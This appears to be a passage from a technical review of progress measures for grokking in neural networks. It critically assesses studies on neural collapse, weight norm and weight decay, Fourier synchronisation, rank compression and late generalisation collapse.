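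In this account, weight decay causes the delay. Under certain assumptions about the network and its initial weights, gradient descent fits the training set within a time proportional to 1/η and collapses the representation within a time proportional to 1/(λη), where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the second limit ten times longer and leaves the first unchanged. The theorem allows for a delay but does not prove there is one, because these are upper limits and collapse could happen much sooner.

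Sakamoto and Sato tested the account on handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained a four-layer MLP on 1,000 images, with initial weights eight times their usual size and five seeds for each strength of weight decay. The within-class variance of the training examples fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network fitted the training set, and stronger weight decay made both the fall and the rise happen earlier. This supports the proposed connection, but the variance did not fall early enough to predict the rise in accuracy.

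Surplus information was a less convenient signal than the variance. Its estimates were sometimes negative, although the true quantity cannot be, and under strong weight decay they fell slightly later than the variance. In a small vision transformer that did not grok, even the variance followed a different trend from test accuracy.

They left out modular arithmetic because they consider its ordered answers closer to regression than to classification. This is debatable, since the usual setup treats the possible answers as unrelated labels. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, measured neural collapse in a two-layer transformer on a modular arithmetic task, averaging over three seeds. Representations began to cluster during memorisation and continued to do so through generalisation, so the early clustering may only be a sign of memorisation.

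Han and colleagues also tested whether generalisation requires collapse. They trained an image classifier while rewarding it for keeping the representations of each class spread out. Clustering decreased for most of training, but validation accuracy did not suffer. This is consistent with the theorems of Sakamoto and Sato, in which low variance is sufficient for low error but not necessary. A network could therefore generalise without triggering an alarm based on collapse.

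Han and colleagues instead favour relative flatness, which measures how little the loss changes when the last layer's weights change slightly, adjusted for the size of the weights. In the grokking transformer, relative flatness changed sharply only around the start of generalisation, so it is more useful for detecting generalisation than for forecasting it. Pushing image classifiers away from flat solutions kept their validation accuracy low until the pressure stopped, which is better causal evidence than most measures have. However, Han and colleagues say it is still unclear how closely these artificial delays resemble ordinary grokking.

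### Separating the representation from the readout

Accuracy depends on both the representation and the readout, the final layer that turns the representation into answers. A network could have a good representation and still score badly because its readout fits only the training examples. Chou and colleagues therefore track the two separately. They use the critical dimension described earlier for the representation, and two other measures for its relationship with the readout.

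One method is to train a linear probe, a new and strongly regularised readout, on the frozen representation at each saved step, using the network's own training examples. If the probe does much better on test examples than the network's own readout, the representation already contains structure that the network is not using.

The other is kernel alignment, which compares two tables covering all pairs of examples, one showing how similar their representations are and the other whether they share a label. In an idealised case, the alignment before normalisation is proportional to how fast a fresh readout would start to learn from the representation. Chou and colleagues compute the alignment on training examples and on test examples, and take the difference. A large difference means that the representation helps the readout fit the training examples in particular.

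In modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, this difference was typically largest during the plateau and shrank as the networks generalised. It was much smaller in comparison networks with settings chosen to remove the delay. The difference therefore indicates when a network has memorised without generalising, but the gap between training and test accuracy already shows that. Calculating it also requires test labels, and Chou and colleagues did not deliberately include comparison networks that memorise and never generalise.

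The gradual fall in critical dimension is more promising as an early signal, but the averages that show it include some runs that did not clearly grok. For the transformer on sparse parity, only one of three seeds clearly grokked.

The separation is most useful for diagnosis. Chou and colleagues re-examined grokking on MNIST using Liu and colleagues' recipe of 1,000 training images and initial weights six times their usual size. Before test accuracy rose, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased, so the representation was getting worse rather than slowly improving. The network's own readout also had a much larger gap between training and test accuracy than the probe did. With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay and both warning signs disappeared.

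Chou and colleagues call this case spurious grokking, because the training recipe first damages the representation and the late rise in accuracy is partly a recovery from that damage. They also note that test accuracy ended at about 80 per cent, while a standard classifier can reach nearly 98 per cent on MNIST, though probably with many more training images. Because they changed the initial weights and the amount of data together, the comparison does not show which change caused the damage.

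This matters for the neural-collapse account because Sakamoto and Sato's main experiment used almost the same setup, with 1,000 MNIST images and initial weights eight times their usual size. The drop in variance they observed may reflect a network recovering from a poor start. Their experiments did not address whether it also occurs when a network finds a rule for modular addition.

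## Evidence from interventions on weight norm and weight decay

Liu and colleagues enlarged the initial weights in their MNIST experiments because they believed that grokking depends on the weight norm. Researchers can also set the norm directly during training to test whether it has a causal effect on grokking. Most progress measures have never been tested for causal effects.

### Why smaller weights might generalise

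Liu and colleagues trained networks at many fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the training and test losses. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped. It is high when the weights are too small to fit the data and close to zero at every larger norm. The test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum near some intermediate norm w_c. A network with a norm well above w_c can therefore fit its training set and still fail on new examples.

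On this account, a network that starts with large weights soon finds a nearby solution that memorises the training data. The gradient of the training loss is then close to zero, so weight decay causes most of the remaining change in the weights. It shrinks them until their norm reaches w_c, where the test loss is low. On modular addition, the same process doesn't require large initial weights, because the norm rises while the network memorises. The norm later falls below its initial value as the network generalises.

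If this is right, keeping the norm small from the start should remove the delay. When Liu and colleagues held the norm of a transformer learning addition modulo 113 at 0.8 times its usual initial value, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Another of their results fits less well, because a network predicting a property of molecules grokked with no weight decay. They attribute this to some implicit regularisation in the training process.

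### How long the norm takes to fall

The account also implies a waiting time. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. If nothing else moves the weights, a norm that starts at w₀ is, after t steps,

w(t) = w₀(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ w₀e^(−ηλt).

Setting this equal to w_c and solving for t gives

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ).

For example, if η = 0.001, λ = 1 and the norm has to fall from 60 to 30, this takes ln 2/0.001, or about 693 steps. Halving the weight decay to 0.5 doubles the time to 1,386 steps. The starting norm matters much less, since each doubling adds only 693 steps at λ = 1.

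Liu and colleagues found that the time to generalise on modular addition was roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay, over about two orders of magnitude. Some seeds were consistently slower than others, but the relation held for each seed. On MNIST it held for weight decay between about 0.1 and 1. Below that range, networks generalised sooner than the relation predicts.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, develop this argument into a theorem about the delay between memorisation time and grokking time. Up to constant factors, their law is

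delay = (1/γ) ln(V_mem/V_post),

where V is the squared norm, measured at memorisation and after grokking, and γ is the rate at which V shrinks. The proof assumes that the gradient is zero on memorised solutions. It also needs an assumption that the test loss stays clearly above its minimum until the norm has fallen far enough, so the theorem takes the link between norm and generalisation partly for granted.

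In their transformers, the squared norm shrank by about 0.14 per cent per step, while ηλ was 0.1 per cent. They conclude that the optimiser, AdamW, amplifies weight decay. But weight decay alone would shrink each weight by 0.1 per cent per step, and therefore the squared norm by about 0.2 per cent. The norm fell more slowly than that, probably because the gradient was still increasing the magnitude of some weights.

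Reducing the weight decay from 1 to 0.1 raised the average grokking time from 2,100 to 12,700 steps, a sixfold increase where the simple 1/λ rule predicts a tenfold one. Truong and colleagues attribute the whole difference to changes in the norms, but the logarithm in the formula fell only from 2.28 to 1.94, which implies an 8.5-fold longer delay. The sixfold figure also includes the time spent memorising, which was about half of the run at λ = 1. Without it, the delay grew about twelvefold. The law therefore predicts only the order of magnitude here.

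At a weight decay of 2, three of ten seeds grokked after more than 40,000 steps, although the average squared norm was about 600 both at memorisation and at the end. This is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's theorems, which states that no delay can occur unless the norm falls.

Predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91 over 49 runs with seven moduli. However, the average delay fell from 2,086 steps for modulus 53 to 585 for modulus 127, so one could have predicted the delay fairly well from the modulus, without measuring the norm. For ten runs that differed only in their seeds, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.02. Those delays are multiples of 200 steps and take only four values, which would weaken any correlation, but there is no sign that the formula predicts which seeds are faster.

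Truong and colleagues also used the law to forecast the delay from only the norm at memorisation and its path over the next 100 steps. Over 60 seeds, the mean absolute error was 34.6 per cent of the true delay, and 57 of the forecasts overestimated the delay. The delays had a standard deviation of about 19 per cent of their mean, so always predicting the average delay from earlier runs would typically have given an error of about 15 per cent.

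### Holding the norm in place

These comparisons cannot show whether the falling norm causes generalisation or merely accompanies it. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, tested this by intervening on the norm.

Networks without attention were first trained freely on addition modulo 59. The average norm at grokking, defined as 90 per cent test accuracy, stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of the addition table used for training varied from 30 to 65 per cent. Within a configuration, the norm varied by only 1 to 2 per cent, so it looks as if the norm has to reach a threshold.

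They then clamped the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of 54.6, its usual value at grokking. To do this, they multiplied all the weights by a common factor after every step, starting from a fixed point after memorisation. Runs with different values of ρ used the same initial weights and training data. The table gives the medians for 16 seeds at a learning rate of 0.001.

| ρ | Held norm | Median grokking time |
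|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every norm, so 54.6 is not a threshold. But the grokking time grew approximately as e^(αρ), with α about 7.5. By this formula, the grokking time increases by a factor of e^(7.5 × 0.3), or about 9.5, from ρ = 0.85 to 1.15, and the measured factor is 9.0. Truong and colleagues report a larger factor of 19 over the wider range from 0.85 to 1.30. The formula would give 29 over that range, but growth slows above about 1.25.

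At a learning rate of 0.001, none of the networks held at ρ = 1.30 had grokked by step 20,000, but at least 12 of the 16 seeds had by step 30,000. The group had earlier concluded that a high norm prevents grokking after training for only 20,000 steps.

Several controls support the causal reading. Networks held at their usual norm grokked at about the same time as unconstrained ones, so the repeated rescaling does not itself cause a delay. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because the norm drifted back. The 19-fold delay is also very unlikely to come from a difference in the size of each update relative to the weights, a rival explanation that Truong and colleagues address and attribute to Lyle and colleagues (2025). Updates of a given size are about a third smaller relative to the weights at ρ = 1.30 than at 0.85, but even raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the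 wait by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

Clamping the weight norm also affects the quantities that depend on it, so the clamp cannot separate the norm's effect from theirs. In these networks, larger weights generally produce larger logits, which lower the training loss and weaken the gradients. Any of these changes could slow generalisation.

Truong and colleagues also argue that the long delays at high norms are not just the effect of weak regularisation, because no setting of weight decay produces such norms. But they compared the clamped runs only with free runs at weight decays of 1 to 8. In another of their experiments, free networks with a weight decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, which matches the clamped norm of 62.8 at ρ = 1.15. If the waiting time is inversely proportional to weight decay, those networks should take 3.3 times as long as networks with a weight decay of 1.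 Clamping the norm at 62.8 instead of 54.6 also multiplied the grokking time by 3.3. Holding the norm up may therefore have much the same effect as weakening weight decay.

The logarithmic delay law describes how long a free norm takes to fall, and the exponential law describes how long a network takes to generalise when its norm cannot fall. Truong and colleagues call the two laws complementary, which is fair as long as the logarithmic law is not taken to mean that a network must wait for its norm to fall before it generalises. The clamped networks generalised without any fall in norm.

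### Why the norm looks concentrated at grokking

Free networks grok at almost the same norm, but this does not require a threshold, because any slowly changing quantity will have similar values whenever a sharp event happens.

Suppose the weight norm has no influence on grokking and falls from 80 towards 50, following 50 + 30e^(−t/1000), where t is the training step. A run that groks at step 3,000 will then have a norm of 51.5, and one that groks at step 6,000 will have a norm of 50.1. The norms differ by less than 3 per cent, although the second run takes twice as long to grok.

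The free runs show a similar pattern. With a weight decay of 3, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the grokking time sevenfold but the norm at grokking by less than 1 per cent. Truong and colleagues also found that the norm was 55.0, 54.6 or 54.2 depending on whether they defined grokking as 80, 90 or 95 per cent test accuracy. These values would be close in any case, because accuracy climbs through that range quickly while the norm barely moves, but they take the closeness as a sign that the norm marks an internal state of the network.

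It is more useful to compare the spread of a measure's values at grokking with how much the measure changes during the plateau. If a norm falls only from 60 to 55, a spread of 1 is a fifth of the total change, and a prediction based on the norm could be wrong by thousands of steps. Spectral entropy also does poorly by this comparison, because its values at grokking were spread over 0.07 after an average fall of only about 0.17.

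### Other tasks and architectures

The usual norm at grokking depends on the settings. It was about 49, 55 and 63 for weight decays of 3, 1 and 0.3, and it rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus went from 29 to 97. Using it therefore requires earlier runs with the same settings. The exponent α varied less, between 7.1 and 7.9 for moduli from 41 to 71. With modulus 31, networks held at ρ = 0.85 did not grok within the budget, so a norm can also be too low.

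Layer normalisation, a common component of transformers, rescales activations to a standard size, so making the weights before it larger has little or no effect on the output. In a one-layer transformer with layer normalisation, the total norm at grokking varied by 15 to 17 per cent across different shares of data used for training. The norm of the unembedding, the last weight matrix, varied by only 3 to 5 per cent, because its scale still affects the logits. But clamping any one group of weights, including the unembedding, at most doubled the grokking time.

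When Truong and colleagues removed layer normalisation, the exponential law returned with an exponent of about 15. Increasing ρ from 0.85 to 1.15 raised the median grokking time from 718 to 73,966 steps, a factor of 103. The law's steepness therefore depends heavily on the architecture.

In networks that grokked on sparse parity, the norm at grokking varied with the amount of training data. Holding the norm high produced the same delays as weakening the weight decay, and the figures for a weight decay of 0.3 suggest the same for modular addition. In the experiments for the logarithmic law, 15 other networks learned sparse parity without delay, and their final squared norm was 1.6 to 2 times its value at memorisation.

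### Objections to the norm as the cause

Several researchers deny that the weight norm explains grokking. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, reported grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews outside the range of norms where Liu and colleagues would expect it. According to Truong and colleagues, this happened even without weight decay and while the norm was increasing. Golechha concluded that the norm is only correlated with grokking and proposed three other measures, which *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes.

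- Activation sparsity measures how many neurons are inactive. Golechha found that it levels off before grokking.
- Absolute weight entropy measures how widely the sizes of the weights are spread. A sharp fall is supposed to signal generalisation.
- Approximate local circuit complexity measures how much the network's output probabilities change when 10 per cent of the weights become zero. A low value is supposed to indicate a stable solution that generalises.

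All three are task-independent. Of the patterns described, only the plateau in activation sparsity clearly comes before grokking, and it is recognisable only after it has lasted for some time.

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, compared networks with equal norms but different structures. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalised, deleted the smallest 60 per cent of its weights, and returned the rest to their initial values. When they trained this subnetwork, its test accuracy rose at nearly the same time as its training accuracy. A full network with its initial weights scaled down to the same norm took much longer to generalise. Subnetworks of the same size chosen by other methods did not speed up generalisation either, so having fewer weights does not explain the effect.

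This shows that two networks with the same initial norm can have very different delays. The norm could still matter during training, because Minegishi and colleagues matched it only at the start. In the clamp study, rescaling the weights once had almost no effect, but holding the norm fixed for the rest of training had a large one. The subnetwork also has an unusual advantage, because the weights to keep were chosen using a network that had already solved the task.

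In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues started from a memorised solution and learned which weights to delete without changing any of the others. Test accuracy reached 92 per cent on average. They see this as evidence that finding a good structure is enough for generalisation. But deleting weights also lowers the norm, so the improvement could come from either the structure or the lower norm.

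Their own progress measure compares the sets of weights that would survive pruning at two moments 2,000 epochs apart. It is the fraction of weights in either set that appear in only one of them. If each set has 100 weights and they share 80, then 40 of the 120 distinct weights appear in only one set, and the value is about 0.33. The measure peaked when test accuracy was changing fastest, so it detects grokking but does not predict it.

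Other kinds of regularisation can also produce grokking. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, used penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights. Truong and colleagues report that the weight norm often grew while those networks generalised.

Truong and colleagues reply that they do not regard the norm as a universal cause. They claim that it controls grokking time only where it sets the scale of the network's outputs, and that its influence weakens with layer normalisation, with penalties on other properties, or on tasks with good solutions at many norms. They add that if the norm affects only the speed of grokking, grokking outside the usual range is unsurprising.

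The reply is a reasonable account of cause, and the experiments with and without layer normalisation support it. It is less helpful for prediction, because an observer would need to know that the task and the regulariser are of the right kind before relying on the norm in a new run. A norm that rises during generalisation also remains hard to explain, since under the exponential law a higher norm should lengthen the delay.

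### Short pulses of weight decay

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, briefly changed weight decay to find out how its effect depends on when it acts. At a chosen point on the plateau, they made ten copies of the network and its optimiser. They raised the weight decay by between 0.05 and 0.25 in five copies and lowered it by the same amounts in the other five. After 500 epochs (each a single training step), they restored the normal value (between 1.5 and 5, depending on the task) and trained each copy until it generalised or reached epoch 40,000.

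They repeated this every 25 epochs along the plateaus of 70 baseline runs, which gave 239,260 branches. The tasks were sparse parity, addition modulo 67 and parity matching, in which the network decides whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity (both even or both odd).

Pulses that changed the weight decay early in the plateau shifted the grokking time in no consistent direction. For later pulses, larger increases in weight decay made the network generalise sooner, and larger decreases delayed generalisation more. On parity matching, this pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before the baseline run reached 90 per cent test accuracy, while accuracy was still at chance level.

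Lin and Wang adapted restricted loss, an existing progress measure, to parity matching and found that it began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. The distance of the weights from their initial values, similar to the quantity that Barak and colleagues plotted, levelled off early in training and then stayed almost constant.

The leads of 4,000 and 50 epochs are not directly comparable, because one is measured to 90 per cent accuracy and the other to the first fall in test loss. Still, restricted loss stayed near chance level for almost the whole plateau, so the pulse responses clearly changed first. The comparison covers only four runs of one task. Lin and Wang did not repeat it on modular addition, where Nanda and colleagues saw excluded loss change thousands of steps early.

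The weight norm was no better as a signal. On parity matching, it stayed within about 4 per cent of its value at memorisation for most of the plateau, and its small changes were unrelated to the emergence of the ordered responses. Lin and Wang explain that the gradient offset the shrinkage from weight decay. Weight decay can therefore affect when a network generalises while the norm hardly changes. Neither the simple waiting-time formula nor the logarithmic law allows for this.

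Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights produced a similar pattern. A stronger penalty made networks generalise sooner, but a clear ordering by penalty strength appeared only shortly before generalisation.

They also tested whether a pulse changes which solution the network finds. For each branch, they took the weights when it first reached 95 per cent test accuracy and interpolated between these and the baseline's weights at the same accuracy. A barrier separates the two solutions if the interpolated weights have a much higher test loss than both endpoints. Early pulses often led to solutions separated from the baseline's by such a barrier. Late pulses still changed the grokking time, but the barrier was close to zero. Late in the plateau, weight decay therefore seems to affect how quickly the network reaches a solution that is already largely determined.

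A simpler explanation is that late pulses leave less time for the networks to drift apart. Lin and Wang tested this by comparing pulses that began only 500 epochs apart, one before the responses became ordered and one just as they did. The earlier pulses sent training in visibly different directions over the next few thousand epochs, and the later ones did not. This counts against the simpler explanation, though the test covered only three runs.

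### Run selection and cost

Lin and Wang selected most of their runs for having a long plateau and a sharp rise in accuracy. Of 1,000 runs on parity matching, 177 reached 95 per cent test accuracy by the end of training and 105 met all the criteria, and the study used the first 30 of these. For sparse parity, it used 24 of 508 runs. The selection probably did not create the main effect, because the 16 runs on modular addition were not screened and gave particularly consistent results. But the figure of 4,000 epochs applies to unusually clean examples of a task on which most networks did not generalise before training ended.

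The selection also removed all 823 failures, the parity-matching runs that ended below 95 per cent. A branch that never generalises has no grokking time, so its response to a pulse is undefined. Without these runs as negative cases, the study cannot provide a false-alarm rate.

The method is also impractical for forecasting. The example run that Lin and Wang describe in detail needed 3,310 branches. Testing one point on the plateau takes ten branches, and the result is available only once they have generalised, by which time the original run would usually have generalised too. The pulse responses are more useful for checking measures that need less compute on finished runs. A measure meant to detect the start of this late phase of the plateau should change at about the step where the responses become ordered.

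## Control experiments on what an early signal shows

Pulse experiments are too resource-intensive for routine use, so most studies rely on the simpler argument that if a quantity changed before test accuracy did, it must be a sign of the coming change. One preprint and its revision show how unreliable this argument can be. Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, measured how many neurons had settled on the same Fourier frequency in small transformers learning modular addition. In all nine configurations, the measure passed its threshold before grokking, by 1,722 steps on average. The paper called it the earliest available predictor of the Fourier circuit and described synchronisation as a causal precursor of grokking. The revised version, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, withdraws both claims and reports new experiments with stronger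 controls.

### The same activations in three orders

For each neuron, the measure averages the activation over all inputs that share an answer, then takes a Fourier transform of these averages to find the frequency at which the neuron varies most. The score is (q − c)/(1 − c), where q is the share of neurons with the most common frequency and c is the share expected by chance. With 48 possible frequencies, c is 0.021, so 60 per cent agreement gives a score of 0.59. The revised study counts a network as synchronised when its score reaches 0.50 or, under a stricter rule, when it stays at or above that level for 500 steps.

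The score depends on the order of the answers in the profile. Numerical order suits addition, but multiplication has a different natural order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. A number's position in this list, counting from zero, is its discrete logarithm, and multiplying two numbers adds their positions modulo 6. For example, 3 and 6 are at positions 1 and 3, and their product, 18, leaves a remainder of 4, which is at position 4.

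Suppose two neurons follow the same wave along this list, one as a cosine and the other as a sine. In discrete-log order, both have frequency 1. In numerical order, the cosine neuron's strongest frequency becomes 3 while the sine neuron's stays at 1, so their frequencies seem to differ even though the network has not changed.

Sivasankar trained 60 networks on modular multiplication, 20 for each of the moduli 59, 97 and 113, and scored the same activations in discrete-log order, in numerical order and in random orders. Under the stricter rule, the discrete-log score reached the threshold before both of the others in 59 of the 60 networks. Each comparison used the same network and formula, so only the order can explain the difference.

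This also corrects a mistake in the first version, which reported that synchronisation came 10,000 steps after grokking on multiplication and concluded that the early signal was specific to addition. That analysis had grouped the inputs by a + b, even though the task was multiplication. In the corrected experiments, synchronisation came before grokking by an average of 1,960, 1,237 and 405 steps for the three moduli. A curve can therefore be flat or late because the researcher chose the wrong basis, even when the network has learned something.

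The same comparison on six small groups, using the matrix representations from Chughtai and colleagues as the basis, gave a less clear result. For permutations of five objects, the reading in this basis came before the reading in the dataset's own order in 19 runs and after it in none. For four groups whose elements are pairs of numbers, the two readings did about equally well, because listing the pairs in the obvious way preserves many of the relevant waves. The order meant to serve as the wrong one was therefore partly right. Before using a scrambled order as a control, it is worth checking how an ideally organised layer would score in it.

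### Levels in untrained networks

An untrained network can still score well above zero, because averaging activations over inputs with the same answer creates some structure by itself, and more in the right basis. For multiplication modulo 97, 95 per cent of untrained networks scored below 0.24 in discrete-log order and below 0.05 in numerical order. A shared threshold of 0.50 therefore favours the discrete-log score, which needs to rise by only 0.26 from these levels, compared with 0.45 for the numerical score.

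To remove the head start, Sivasankar set each threshold at an equal rise above the untrained level. For rises from 0.10 to 0.35, the discrete-log reading still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks at every modulus. But the advantage over random orders disappeared for the symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon. About half of the organised activity in those networks was in one-dimensional representations, which the measure does not count.

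The first version instead used a permutation test that shuffled the neurons' strongest frequencies among the neurons. Shuffling cannot change how many neurons share a frequency, so every shuffle gave the same score and the test provided no baseline for the real score. Random noise is also a poor baseline. On permutations of five objects, 95 per cent of noise profiles scored below 0.08, whereas the 95th percentile for untrained networks was 0.40.

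### Memorisation as a rival signal

In the revised study, memorisation came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and its average lead was longer than synchronisation's in each of the nine tasks. The first version had treated synchronisation's nine positive leads out of nine as strong evidence, with a p-value of about 0.004, but memorisation would pass the same test.

In each task, all the runs memorised at the same checkpoint, so memorisation time could not distinguish a fast run from a slow one. Synchronisation times varied between seeds, but their rank correlation with grokking times, pooled over the tasks, was only 0.18. The highest correlation for a single task was 0.53, which was not significant after correction for testing nine tasks.

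A forecaster might instead predict a run's grokking time by adding the average lead to its synchronisation time. In eight of the nine tasks, this would have been less accurate than ignoring the measure and predicting the average grokking time. In one of these tasks, the standard deviation was 208 steps for grokking times and 816 steps for the gap between synchronisation and grokking. This comparison across seeds tests whether a measure contains any information about an individual run, which the sign of the lead does not test.

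The two kinds of result are compatible. The comparison between orders is good evidence that structure exists by a certain step, because all the readings share the same memorisation time, but it does not show that this structure determines when the network will generalise. The network may not rely mainly on the layer in question. In one earlier run on modular addition, removing that layer lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, whereas removing any other major component lowered it by at least 88.

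### Why the causal claim failed

The causal claim in the first version rested on an experiment with weight decay. Sivasankar took a network at step 1,000, when its neurons were already largely synchronised, and continued training with different strengths of weight decay. With a weight decay of 1, the network took another 3,000 steps to grok. With 2 it took 1,500, and with 3 it took 1,000. Sivasankar concluded that the circuit was already complete and that grokking was delayed only until weight decay removed the memorised solution.

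The experiment changed weight decay, not synchronisation, so it could not show what synchronisation causes. It also gave only weak evidence that the circuit was complete. In the original run, the typical neuron did not settle on a single frequency until step 2,500, but the copy with a weight decay of 3 had grokked by step 2,000. Stronger weight decay could have sped up the formation of the circuit as well as the removal of memorisation.

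The revision also drops the first version's timing law for weight decay and its comparison with restricted loss, in which synchronisation came first in all nine configurations. Some of these results had inconsistent numbers. Sivasankar did not re-examine them and no longer relies on them.

A causal test has to change the signal itself, as Han and colleagues did with neural collapse. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, collapse leads to relative flatness. Two measures can therefore change together near grokking even if only one affects generalisation.

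### Compression that continues after grokking

Sivasankar's controls concern signals that change early. The opposite problem is measuring a network at the moment of grokking and treating the value as a description of its final solution. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) examined this practice for the embedding's effective rank, roughly the number of directions in use. Truong was also the lead author of the studies of spectral entropy and weight norm discussed above.

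The main experiments trained multilayer perceptrons on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, with the weight norm held at a different level in each group of runs. In the groups that fully generalised, the effective rank at grokking was typically three to five times its final value, though on addition the rank fell from about 50 to 7 in the fastest groups and from about 10 to 4 in the slowest.

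Effective rank at grokking can be a misleading guide to the final rank. Two groups with neighbouring norms had effective ranks of 46 and 48 at grokking, but by the end of training the first had fallen only to 42 and the second to 12. The first group also stopped just short of perfect test accuracy.

After test accuracy reached 90 per cent, the rank took a median of 18,000 more steps on addition and 17,000 on multiplication to complete most of its fall. This was about as long as the networks had taken to grok. Truong looked for the end of compression only after grokking, so the delay could not be negative. It could have been short, but the median stayed above 10,000 steps when the criterion for "most of its fall" was stricter or looser.

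The networks reached high test accuracy while their embeddings still had a high rank, so generalisation does not require a fully compressed embedding. The part of the fall in rank that comes before grokking might still contribute to generalisation, and so might other kinds of compression. In transformers, for example, the spectral entropy of activations fell before grokking.

How much of the fall comes before grokking depends on the architecture. Truong compared three networks under ordinary weight decay.

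| Network | Share of the fall in rank completed by grokking | Rank at grokking relative to final rank |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without layer normalisation | 87% | about 1.5 times |
| Multilayer perceptron | 66% | about 1.5 times |
| The same transformer with layer normalisation | 25% | about 3.2 times |

If the rank starts at 50 and ends at 10, it will be about 15 at grokking in the transformer without layer normalisation and 40 in the one with it. An alarm triggered at a rank of 20 would therefore go off before grokking in the transformer without layer normalisation, but long after it in the other. Compression can predict generalisation in some architectures, but its timing does not carry over to others. The exact figures are uncertain because this comparison used few seeds and only 60,000 steps.

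Truong suspected that layer normalisation delays compression because it makes the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs. To test this, Truong fixed the criteria for success in advance and added a simpler normalisation to the embedding alone. That network had completed 90 per cent of its compression by the time it grokked, so the explanation failed. Other possible causes of the delay include the other operations in layer normalisation and its use throughout the network instead of at one point.

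The rank may change again after it levels off. In some perceptrons with weak weight decay, it levelled off at about 22 after grokking, then fell to about 4 much later as the weight norm roughly doubled. Stopping training at the first plateau would have given the wrong final rank.

Truong does not identify a published study that reached a false conclusion by reading the rank too early. A value measured at grokking can legitimately be used to set an alarm threshold, since a threshold only has to mark the event, but using that value to compare the complexity of finished solutions is a problem. The audit cites the lead of 500 to 3,000 steps in Sivasankar's first version as an example of a quantity that moves before grokking, a result Sivasankar no longer relies on in the revision.

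### Losing the ability to generalise

Networks can also lose the ability to generalise after gaining it. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a perceptron on 1,000 MNIST images for ten million steps without weight decay. Its test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to about 50 per cent, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this anti-grokking. It differs from the ungrokking of Varma and colleagues, which requires weight decay and a smaller training set.

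*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* also tested a transformer trained on modular addition, whose average test accuracy fell from 97 to 68 per cent. The paper describes the collapse as a return to chance, but chance accuracy is 10 per cent on the digit task and below 1 per cent on the addition task.

The collapse is a useful test for progress measures because training accuracy is perfect and test accuracy is low both before grokking and after the collapse. If a measure tracks generalisation rather than time spent training, it should move back when the model stops generalising.

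Prakash and Martin's main signal is the correlation trap. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix with N rows and compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, where W is the shuffled matrix. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the eigenvalues for a large matrix of independent random entries with variance σ² lie within a fixed range, which is 0 to 4σ² if the matrix is square. A correlation trap is an eigenvalue clearly above this range.

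Their secondary signal, α, comes from the unshuffled matrix. The density of large eigenvalues λ is proportional to λ^(−α), so doubling λ divides the density by 4 if α = 2 and by 2 if α = 1. In their theory, 2 is the ideal value and anything lower is a sign of overfitting.

| Measure | Before grokking | Near the peak | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traps, MNIST | 0 | 0 | 7.5 in the first layer, 1 in the second |
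| Traps per layer, modular addition | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Average α, MNIST | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Average α, modular addition | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

In both tasks, traps appeared only with the collapse. α behaved less consistently. It fell below 2 on MNIST, but on modular addition it returned almost to its value before grokking, so it could not be used to distinguish the two phases. The timing of the drop on MNIST is also unclear, because the 2025 paper reports it before and during the collapse, and the later paper reports it just afterwards.

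The other measures did worse. Without weight decay, the weight norm kept growing. Activation sparsity continued to rise, as it had before grokking, and local circuit complexity stayed low. In the 2025 paper, absolute weight entropy fell sharply during the collapse. Golechha had proposed this change as a sign of generalisation, so an alarm based on it would have given a false positive during the collapse.

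A Fourier measure could have detected the collapse on modular addition. According to the published values, the embedding's six strongest components held 28 per cent of its energy before grokking, 89 per cent near the peak and 12 per cent after the collapse. But the average logits kept the same frequencies throughout and still favoured the right answer, so restricted loss might have stayed low, because calculating it removes whatever was interfering with the circuit.

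Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, repeated the MNIST experiment in ten runs and found the same pattern in a language-model architecture trained on synthetic facts. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps their values, so a trap must reflect an unusual set of values. In a 200-by-200 layer, a single weight more than about 28 times the typical size is enough to produce one. When they set the largest weights to zero, one for each trap, the number of traps fell from 38 to 23, so a few extreme weights explain only part of the signal.

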